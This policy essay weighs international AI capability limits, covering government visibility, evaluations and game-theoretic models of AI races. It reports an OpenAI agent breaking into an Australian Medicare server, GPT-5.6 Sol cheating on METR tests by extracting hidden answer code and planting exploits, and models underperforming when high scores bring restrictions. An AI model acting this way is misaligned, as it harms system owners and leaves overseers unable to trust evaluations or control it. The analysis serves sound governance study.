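# International limits on AI capabilities when governments see the risks only partially

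## What a capability limit is, and what governments can and cannot see

An international limit on AI capabilities is an agreement among states that nobody will build AI systems above a certain level or with a particular ability. It would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These systems write software, answer scientific questions and hold conversations. More and more of them work as agents, which plan and use tools, such as web browsers, with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all frontier systems, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly set up the 40-member panel in 2025.

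Capability here means what a system can do when it or its user tries, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A model (the trained program inside an AI system) that can write working malware has that capability even if its developer has taught it to refuse. There may be a danger point, a level of capability beyond which people can no longer reliably prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Nobody knows where the danger point would be. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, though since 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general.

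### Limits on capabilities and limits on uses

A capability limit restricts what AI systems people may build, whereas a rule on use restricts what they may do with an existing system, such as connecting it to a power grid. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, lists three conditions for a severe loss of control. An AI system must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must have a tendency to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere with enough access to do harm. Rules on use address the deployment, and safety training addresses the tendency. A capability limit would prevent the abilities from coming into existence, so it should still protect people when the training fails or somebody breaks a rule on use. States could write such a limit as a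 compute cap, a ceiling on the computing power used to train one system, whereas a red line usually prohibits a use or a behaviour.

One reason to limit capabilities before any harm has occurred is that the worst harm may be permanent. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as an event after which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, so penalties or repairs could accomplish little. Rules on use can also be hard to enforce. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies or watch how they are used. Even when developers keep a model on their own machines, the United Nations panel rates their ability to prevent misuse as currently insufficient. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs one of these scientific efforts and co-chairs the other, said in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary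 report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow.

There are serious arguments against capability limits. The ability to write good code is also the ability to write malware, so a limit strict enough to exclude malware will probably exclude some useful coding ability too. Some of the benefits at stake have already been demonstrated. The UN panel cites agents in automated chemistry laboratories that sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. And some experts consider loss of control implausible, because they expect either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If they are right, a capability limit gives up benefits to prevent something that would not have happened, and rules on use would have been enough.

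States can agree on a capability limit, and keep to it, only if they have some idea of which systems exist and how capable they are. A government may not know what its own companies have built but not released, or what rival states have built. In both cases someone does know and could in principle tell it. A government may also not know what a system can really do, or the level of capability at which control fails. The developer may know little more than the government about either.

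### What companies have built but not released

Governments learn about frontier AI largely from the firms that make it. The law requires some disclosures, but the United Nations panel found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

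A breach in Australia illustrates how slowly news can travel. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), by Tom Williams in Information Age, reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister had tabled in the Australian parliament. On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Canberra), an internal agent at the American company OpenAI was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

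OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The delay angered the government. OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing billions of test and training runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, and numerous other platforms in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, publicly complained about the company's slowness and wanted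 to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

Eighty-three days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI had the incident on file for the last 29 days, and a strict duty to report could have prevented most of that delay. For most of the time before that, the company did not know about the breach either. A good part of the delay arose because the company had not yet looked at its own records, although such gaps are usually attributed to firms keeping secrets from the state.

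The US government may well have better access to information from American companies such as OpenAI than the Australian government does. But the Australians had an advantage that governments will often lack, because the agent left traces on a government server. Outsiders would find no such traces if a model stayed in its developer's data centre and didn't break into other systems.

### What rival states have built

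A government may not be told anything about a rival state's systems. The public evidence from 2026 on this gap is indirect and consists mainly of what outsiders can count. According to the United Nations panel, in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of chips that work together), China held 15% and the rest of the world held 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, and Chinese institutions produced 35.

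The American figure covers only known clusters, so it does not support The Indian Express's description of it as a share of all the world's AI computing capacity. The count of models is also likely to miss secret systems. Lists of this kind commonly follow the criteria of Epoch, a research organisation, which considers a model notable if it sets a record on a test, collects over 1,000 citations, has historical significance, attracts over a million monthly users or costs more than $1 million to train. A secret system would have trouble meeting most of these criteria, and outsiders would not know its cost.

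Hardware is also an uncertain guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues found that techniques applied after initial training, and letting a model compute for longer before it answers, accounted for more of the improvement in AI over the year to early 2026 than they had before. Two states with the same number of chips could therefore have systems of quite different strength. A government that knew exactly what hardware its rival had would learn little more than roughly what the rival could train.

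### What a tested system can really do

If a government does get access to a system, it can run capability evaluations, which test what the system can do and especially whether it has dangerous abilities. The most instructive case of 2026 for judging how much a government could learn this way is an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by the non-profit research group METR (2026).

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself runs. To work out the horizon, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day and records how consistently the model completes each one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much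 its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the procedure in plain language.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests it would face. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

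| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can manage doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, a factor of 24 corresponds to roughly 18 to 32 months of progress. If a treaty banned systems with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, the same model, on the same data, would comply under METR's standard method and break the treaty under either of the others.

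It isn't obvious which method such a treaty should use. If a cheat is scored as a failure, the model is recorded as unable to do the task when it may only have found a shortcut first, but scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it never did. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks also wants to know whether a model can extract hidden code, even when the model does so to cheat.

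METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That inference is reasonable, but a rival government would notice that it relies partly on the developer's own numbers and that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions and that the public should not mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

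Some models can recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Such models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and may score below their real ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, but did not report that the model held back. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment. This is a particular problem for capability limits, under which a high score always leads to restrictions. The UN panel adds that people could instruct a model to underperform, so a state could hide a model's ability even if the model would not underperform on its own.

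Good behaviour in a test may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models show much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection.

Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities. The answers may have been in its training data, and high scores often exaggerate how useful a system is for real work. So a government cannot correct for test errors just by adding a safety margin to every score.

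### Where control fails

Even a perfect test would not settle what score is too high. The abilities that Bengio and colleagues connect with loss of control include long-range planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and copying oneself to new machines. Experts disagree about which combination of these would be enough, and at what level. The abilities may also interact in ways that nobody yet understands, so a system could stay below an agreed threshold on every one of them and still be dangerous. The danger also depends on how a model is deployed, since a model with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. This gives opponents of capability limits one of their better arguments, which is that a single ceiling will be too strict for some settings and too loose for others.

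The events of 2026 show how hard it is to judge how close AI systems are to the danger point. In February, Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. One reason they gave was that agents lost track of longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Four months later, OpenAI's agent, which in Albanese's words "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", found a way around an obstacle on the Medicare portal.

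Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the breach brings the danger point closer, because there is no agreed scale for rating such incidents. One might see it as an early form of the abilities on the list. Another might see an agent without its usual safeguards that came upon an old server with a security hole. The second reading seems more plausible. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access afterwards, and METR still thought in June that a lack of capability was the more important barrier between current models and a catastrophic loss of control.

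The closest thing to an official danger point today is the risk thresholds that companies write for themselves. The United Nations panel observes that developers define these without standardised tests or outside verification. Developers also cannot always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

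### The evidence dilemma

Governments therefore face what both groups of authors call the evidence dilemma. As the UN panel describes it, policymakers need evidence to make decisions of this weight, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. UN Secretary-General António Guterres's conclusion at the launch was "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He was asking for shared rules in general. Neither he nor the panel, whose mandate keeps it from prescribing policy, called for a limit on capabilities.

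Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which waiting can leave a society exposed, but acting too early can entrench measures that don't work or that do harm. States could make the second mistake by tying a capability limit to a test that later turns out to measure the wrong thing. For most technologies, a sensible government would run a small trial, watch for damage and adjust. With loss of control, trials can't locate the danger point in time, because governments could only confirm where it lies by observing a system that people had already failed to stop.

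The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to harder tests, methods for examining the inside of a model, and monitoring after release. Each of these takes time, and the systems change in the meantime. If task lengths keep doubling every four to seven months, a government that spends a year gathering evidence about today's systems will have to apply it to systems that can handle tasks three to eight times as long.

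## When rival states would choose to hold back

A government that cannot wait for better evidence must choose between pushing ahead and holding back, and the better choice usually depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory is the standard tool for analyzing such choices. The analyst lists each state's options, assigns each state a payoff for every combination of choices, and looks for stable combinations, in which no state could do better by changing only its own choice.

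People who consider an AI race unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Neither state can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking its own. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, both states would also be better off holding back, but each wants to do so as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and mistrust alone can cause a race.

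In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty needs rewards or penalties large enough to change what the states want, whereas in a trust dilemma it mostly has to convince each state that the other is complying. Two states might race in either dilemma, so an observer can't tell from the race alone which one they are in.

### A simplified example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Its structure comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

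In a simple model, two equally capable states are competing to build superintelligence. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1 to a state, and losing to a rival that wins without one is worth 0. Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it is slower, but it can still win, and its win is always safe. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one races and the other pauses, the racer wins 90% of the time. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −C to each state. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

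| One state's expected payoff | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| It races | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's expected prize from 0.5 to 0.765, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 13.5% (90% times 15%). Racing is the better choice only if C is below about 2.0, which is the gain of 0.265 divided by the added risk of 0.135.

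Now suppose the rival races, which already creates a 13.5% chance of catastrophe. Joining the race adds only 1.5 percentage points to that risk and raises a state's expected prize from 0.1 to 0.425, so the state should join unless C is above about 21.7.

Racing is therefore always better when C is below 2.0, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Pausing is always better when C is above 21.7. Between these cutoffs, each state does best by copying the other, which makes the game a trust dilemma. This middle range is wide because a state can prevent most of the danger only while its rival also holds back.

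### When the two states disagree about the risk

So far both states have believed that a racer's win carries a 15% risk. If one of them instead believes the risk is 5%, its lower cutoff rises from about 2.0 to about 7.9. When C is 5, this state will race even if its rival pauses, because it expects 0.63 from racing alone and 0.5 from a mutual pause.

The other state still believes the risk is 15% and would have held back if its rival had. But it can see that its rival will race, and it prefers racing (−0.325) to pausing while its rival races (−0.575). Both states therefore race, even though they agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and only one thinks the gamble is worthwhile.

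The less worried state doesn't get what it wanted either. By its own estimate, a mutual race is worth 0.225, less than half the value of a mutual pause. It might sincerely favour an agreement, sign it, and still find that it would gain by cheating. Even perfect verification that the worried state had paused would not remove this incentive. The agreement could survive if new evidence brought the two states' estimates of the risk closer together, or if the less worried state knew that its rival would notice any cheating and respond quickly. In the second case, it would be choosing between a mutual pause and a mutual race.

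At C = 5, a state will race against a pausing rival unless it puts the risk above about 7.4%. An agreement could therefore fail because one government estimates the risk at 7% and another at 8%, and nobody can measure the risk to within a percentage point. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. They also note that median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%, so governments could find respectable support for either 5% or 15%.

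### Unequal states and the size of the prize

The full model has four variables: the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage (how much better it is to win than to lose safely), the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and "technological uncertainty". Together they produce four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

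Subversion can't occur between equals, but it can occur if, for example, one state is far enough ahead to win 90% of the time when both make the same choice. By the preprint's formulas, the laggard can then raise its chance of winning from 10% to 50% by racing while the front-runner pauses. If C is 4, the front-runner prefers to pause even if the laggard races, because it still has a good chance of winning safely and does not want to add to the danger. The laggard prefers to race whatever the front-runner does, so the front-runner's pause improves the laggard's chance of winning without leading it to pause too.

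The other variables move the cutoffs. The formulas give the following values for two equal states:

| Setting | Racing is always better below | Pausing is always better above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (0.2) | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty (0.1) | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

Restraint seems easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. A state that expects to get cheap medicines from a rival's success will be less desperate to win than one that expects to lose its independence.

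Roussel and colleagues show that states have less reason to race when extra speed does less to improve their chances of winning. They interpret this as evidence that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence encourages restraint. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, and the variable they treat as uncertainty determines how much the outcome depends on luck rather than on a lead in capability or a sprint.

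They also argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit. Most of this evidence concerns the views of researchers and the public, but the outcome of the game depends on what governments believe. The declaration is weak evidence that a government would stop a project, because a government gives up much less by signing a declaration.

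### Why a race might defeat itself

Much of the case for restraint depends on C being large. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that supporters of a race are already committed to this. They take as given two beliefs that motivate such a race, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect a race to create three kinds of danger for a state that enters it.

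One danger of a race to superintelligence is war. To give the leader a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a superintelligence would have to be able to defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival would then have a reason to attack while its deterrent still worked. It might not attack if it did not understand how much of an advantage superintelligence would give, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no need to race either. The leader could try to keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then it would have to be close behind, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

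A state that escaped war could still lose control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage is likely to be decisive only if capabilities improve too fast for anyone to catch up, and that methods of control are least likely to keep up then. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could end the democracy that an American project was meant to protect.

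If all this is right, racing is a bad choice even for the state that wins, and the states face a trust dilemma. The paper illustrates it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 2 for a lone defector and 0 for the other state. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

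How confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too depends heavily on the payoffs. In the simplified example, when both states believe in the 15% risk, the required confidence is about 14% if C is 10, about 38% if C is 5, and about 67% if C is 3. States that fear catastrophe only moderately will need good evidence of each other's restraint.

In another example, a state rationally goes ahead. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if the chance of China building it fell below 10%, and an agreement with decent verification might lower it that far.

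I find the argument hard to resist when it is aimed at people who want to race for military dominance.

Katzke and Futerman's argument has less force against a government that wants only an ordinary technological lead. They accept that a state can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence. But nobody knows where the danger point is, so a state could reach it while pursuing only an ordinary lead. They also assume that governments are well informed, which is a demanding assumption given how little governments can currently see.

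### When a laggard gambles

In the preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state will deploy a technology before it knows how to use it safely. In their model, two states learn about the technology over many periods, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

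A disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. Without one, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them. Friendly states have an e close to 0, because neither minds much if the other wins.

If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of success, the laggard waits. The danger then rises if it catches up, because both states have something to gain from deploying early. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of success, the laggard takes the risk of deploying early. The leader may also take more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it is more careful.

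A large lead is commonly thought to allow time for safety, and it may do so if the rival has given up or doesn't much mind losing. But an agreement that kept a hostile and capable rival slightly behind might leave it in the position where gambling on safety is most attractive.

The paper also shows how safety research can backfire. In one of its examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back until it catches up. Above 20%, the leader waits too. A modest safety improvement that took the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because states would deploy versions they had been afraid to use, though larger improvements would still help.

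These results describe the safest equilibrium available, so real states could do worse. They also depend on the assumption that disaster is worse than losing. A government that considered defeat as bad as annihilation would fall outside the model and would presumably be more willing to gamble.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A laggard has more reason to hold back if the leader offers it something. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary paper, the leader offers technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries run them safely.

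In the model, two states do AI research that brings immediate benefits, sometimes causes accidents that hurt both, and may eventually lead one of them to a transformative breakthrough. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without doing research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

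Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology with it would work. If the leader pays in money, its lead keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it never agrees. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

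Whether the bargain works also depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win. When it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't think it is worth sharing with to avoid a race. If losing would do much less harm, the bargain fails at every distance, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier.

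Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret and, separately, a leader that can hide its discoveries. In both cases the bargain is still possible under some conditions, such as when the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents would be very damaging. So a bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring, but monitoring makes one possible in more cases.

One historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the text that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 also promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Historians disagree about whether the United States regarded this as a trade. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian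 nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. The same worry applies to AI because its useful and dangerous abilities overlap.

A more basic difficulty with applying the bargain to capability limits is that it restrains only the laggard, while the leader continues to the breakthrough. In the model, accidents come from research before the breakthrough, which itself harms only the state that loses the race. If the breakthrough could destroy both states, the leader would have to stop too, and shared technology would have to be a reward for complying with a limit that bound them both.

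### The case that racing stays dominant

Sceptics can accept the mathematics of the trust dilemma but dispute the numbers put into it, and so still expect states to race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that states will tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until states have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, where each state knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

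A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to wait. In the simplified example, if a state puts the risk at 1%, C must exceed about 43 before it will hold back, even if its rival pauses. The prize may also be enormous. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a leader might expect superintelligence to save him from ageing and death. Someone who thinks like this may accept risks that would look absurd if judged by his country's interests.

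Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which responded to a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment, and warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it has little bearing on stopping together, because a state in a trust dilemma should also race if its rival is racing.

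The LessWrong post gives the best opposing argument. If both states stop completely, neither can lose to the other, so if each believes the other has stopped, only the hope of winning gives it a reason to restart. The post calculates that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to make a lone racer better off stopping. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough.

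Whether racing is the dominant strategy therefore depends on what governments believe and want, and the structure of the competition does not settle it. Racing may well be dominant for some governments today, but better evidence about the risk could change that, which it could not do if the race were a prisoner's dilemma by nature.

### Testing the assumptions

"Pause" refers to quite different policies in these models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pausing state can still win, whereas in the LessWrong post nobody builds anything during a mutual pause. A capability limit is closer to a complete halt. It will be easier to keep for a state that is reasonably content with its position than for one that hopes superintelligence will transform that position. Suppose that, in the simplified example, nobody wins under a mutual pause and a lone racer always wins. A state that values the present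 no more than a safe loss will then race alone if C is below about 5.7. If it values the present halfway between losing and winning, the cutoff falls to about 2.3.

Most of the models have two players, which is defensible while the United States and China dominate frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues expect that extra competitors would make a moratorium harder, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that their main results hold with three or more racers. Treating each state as a single player also hides differing interests within it. For example, an American president facing an election in two years may value an early lead more than the country as a whole does.

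Roussel and colleagues assume that rivals move once and simultaneously, as do Abraham and colleagues in their basic model. This leaves out the chance to watch a rival and respond. The trust dilemma remains in models that include it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously. Racing was the only equilibrium at low risk, both racing and restraint were possible at intermediate risk, and restraint was the only equilibrium at high risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

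*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the risk from unsafe development accumulates. In every round, unsafe development earns more points than safe development, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones (2 points each against 1). But unsafe play also adds to the risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, mutual safety has the higher expected score, even though unsafe development still earns more in each round. A government that looks only at the next step could therefore race into an outcome it would have rejected at the start.

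Repeated play helps states cooperate only if they can respond to cheating in a later round. If one successful sprint to superintelligence would settle the contest, a state that discovered its rival's cheating afterwards could do nothing about it. The threat to resume racing deters cheating most while both states are still some way from superintelligence.

In the simplified example, states are more willing to join a rival's race when a catastrophe would hit both of them, because staying out offers little protection and a state that sees its rival racing may as well try to win. If a catastrophe instead harmed only the state that caused it, a state could escape the danger by staying out. The cutoff for joining a rival's race would then fall from 21.7 to about 4.3, while the cutoff for racing against a pausing rival would stay at about 2.0.

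Whether states hold back therefore depends heavily on which danger they have in mind. Loss of control over a superintelligence would probably threaten everyone. An accident with a less capable system might hurt mainly the country that deployed it, and that country's rival could then safely wait. The models also usually assume that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the loser could later build an uncontrollable system of its own, winning would be worth less. According to the LessWrong post, both states would then prefer to pause when the risk is high, whatever the other did.

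## How uncertainty and disclosure change the incentive to race

In most of these models, each state knows how capable its rival is, what its rival wants and how dangerous the technology is. Real governments are unsure about all three. Learning about a rival's capability can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on what the states can do with the information.

### When it is safer not to know

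*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e again measures enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is no better than a disaster.

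A team's skill is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Neither team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
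|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. In the top row, if a team that knows nothing lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 1% risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety.

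A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak, because it expects to lose otherwise, and can be careful if it is strong. A disaster is therefore likely only if the winner is weak, which means both teams must be weak. When both teams know both skill levels, the danger comes from close races, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time. If skill varies widely, two teams are more likely to be close in skill than both weak, so full information is the most dangerous case in the top two rows.

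In the bottom row, the teams are friendlier, so a team that knows it is slightly behind is more willing to let its rival win safely. This makes full information safer than private knowledge. When μ is at least 1 + e, full information is more dangerous than private knowledge if μ is above ((1 + e)² + e²) / 3e. This threshold is about 1.7 when e is 0.5 and about 4.1 when e is 0.1. At maximum enmity, full information is more dangerous whenever μ is above 1.

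Armstrong and colleagues thought that complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard it would be to build AI. That assumption is less realistic now, because governments have a fair idea of who is ahead, even though they may not know exactly what their countries' systems can do.

### Close rivals and distant ones

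In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where lead is its score minus the other state's and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, a 65% chance if m is 6 and an 88% chance if m is 20.

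Disclosure reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart, because the laggard sees little point in taking risks and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. But states that discover they are close together cut corners to get ahead.

When the race is not very decisive, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, even against a close rival. The calming effect then prevails, and public information is safer than private information. In a very decisive race, a small advantage almost guarantees victory, and disclosure can be the more dangerous option. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes when m is 6. However decisive the race is, states that know nobody's capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

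High decisiveness alone does not make disclosure harmful. If luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas determine when disclosure becomes harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a stricter condition, apparently because they cube a term that should be squared. In their example, the formulas give a risk of about 49% without luck, whether or not the states disclose their capabilities.

The race for the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily to speed up the work and went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had feared that it could ignite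 the atmosphere. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and become riskier as the way to reach the goal became clearer.

The historical evidence on disclosure is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet boasting about missiles in the late 1950s convinced the United States that it was far behind, and that honest disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up. By 1961, the Americans knew that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States had over 1,000 by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, fits the theory better. It revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States revived a delayed programme and launched its own satellite within four months.

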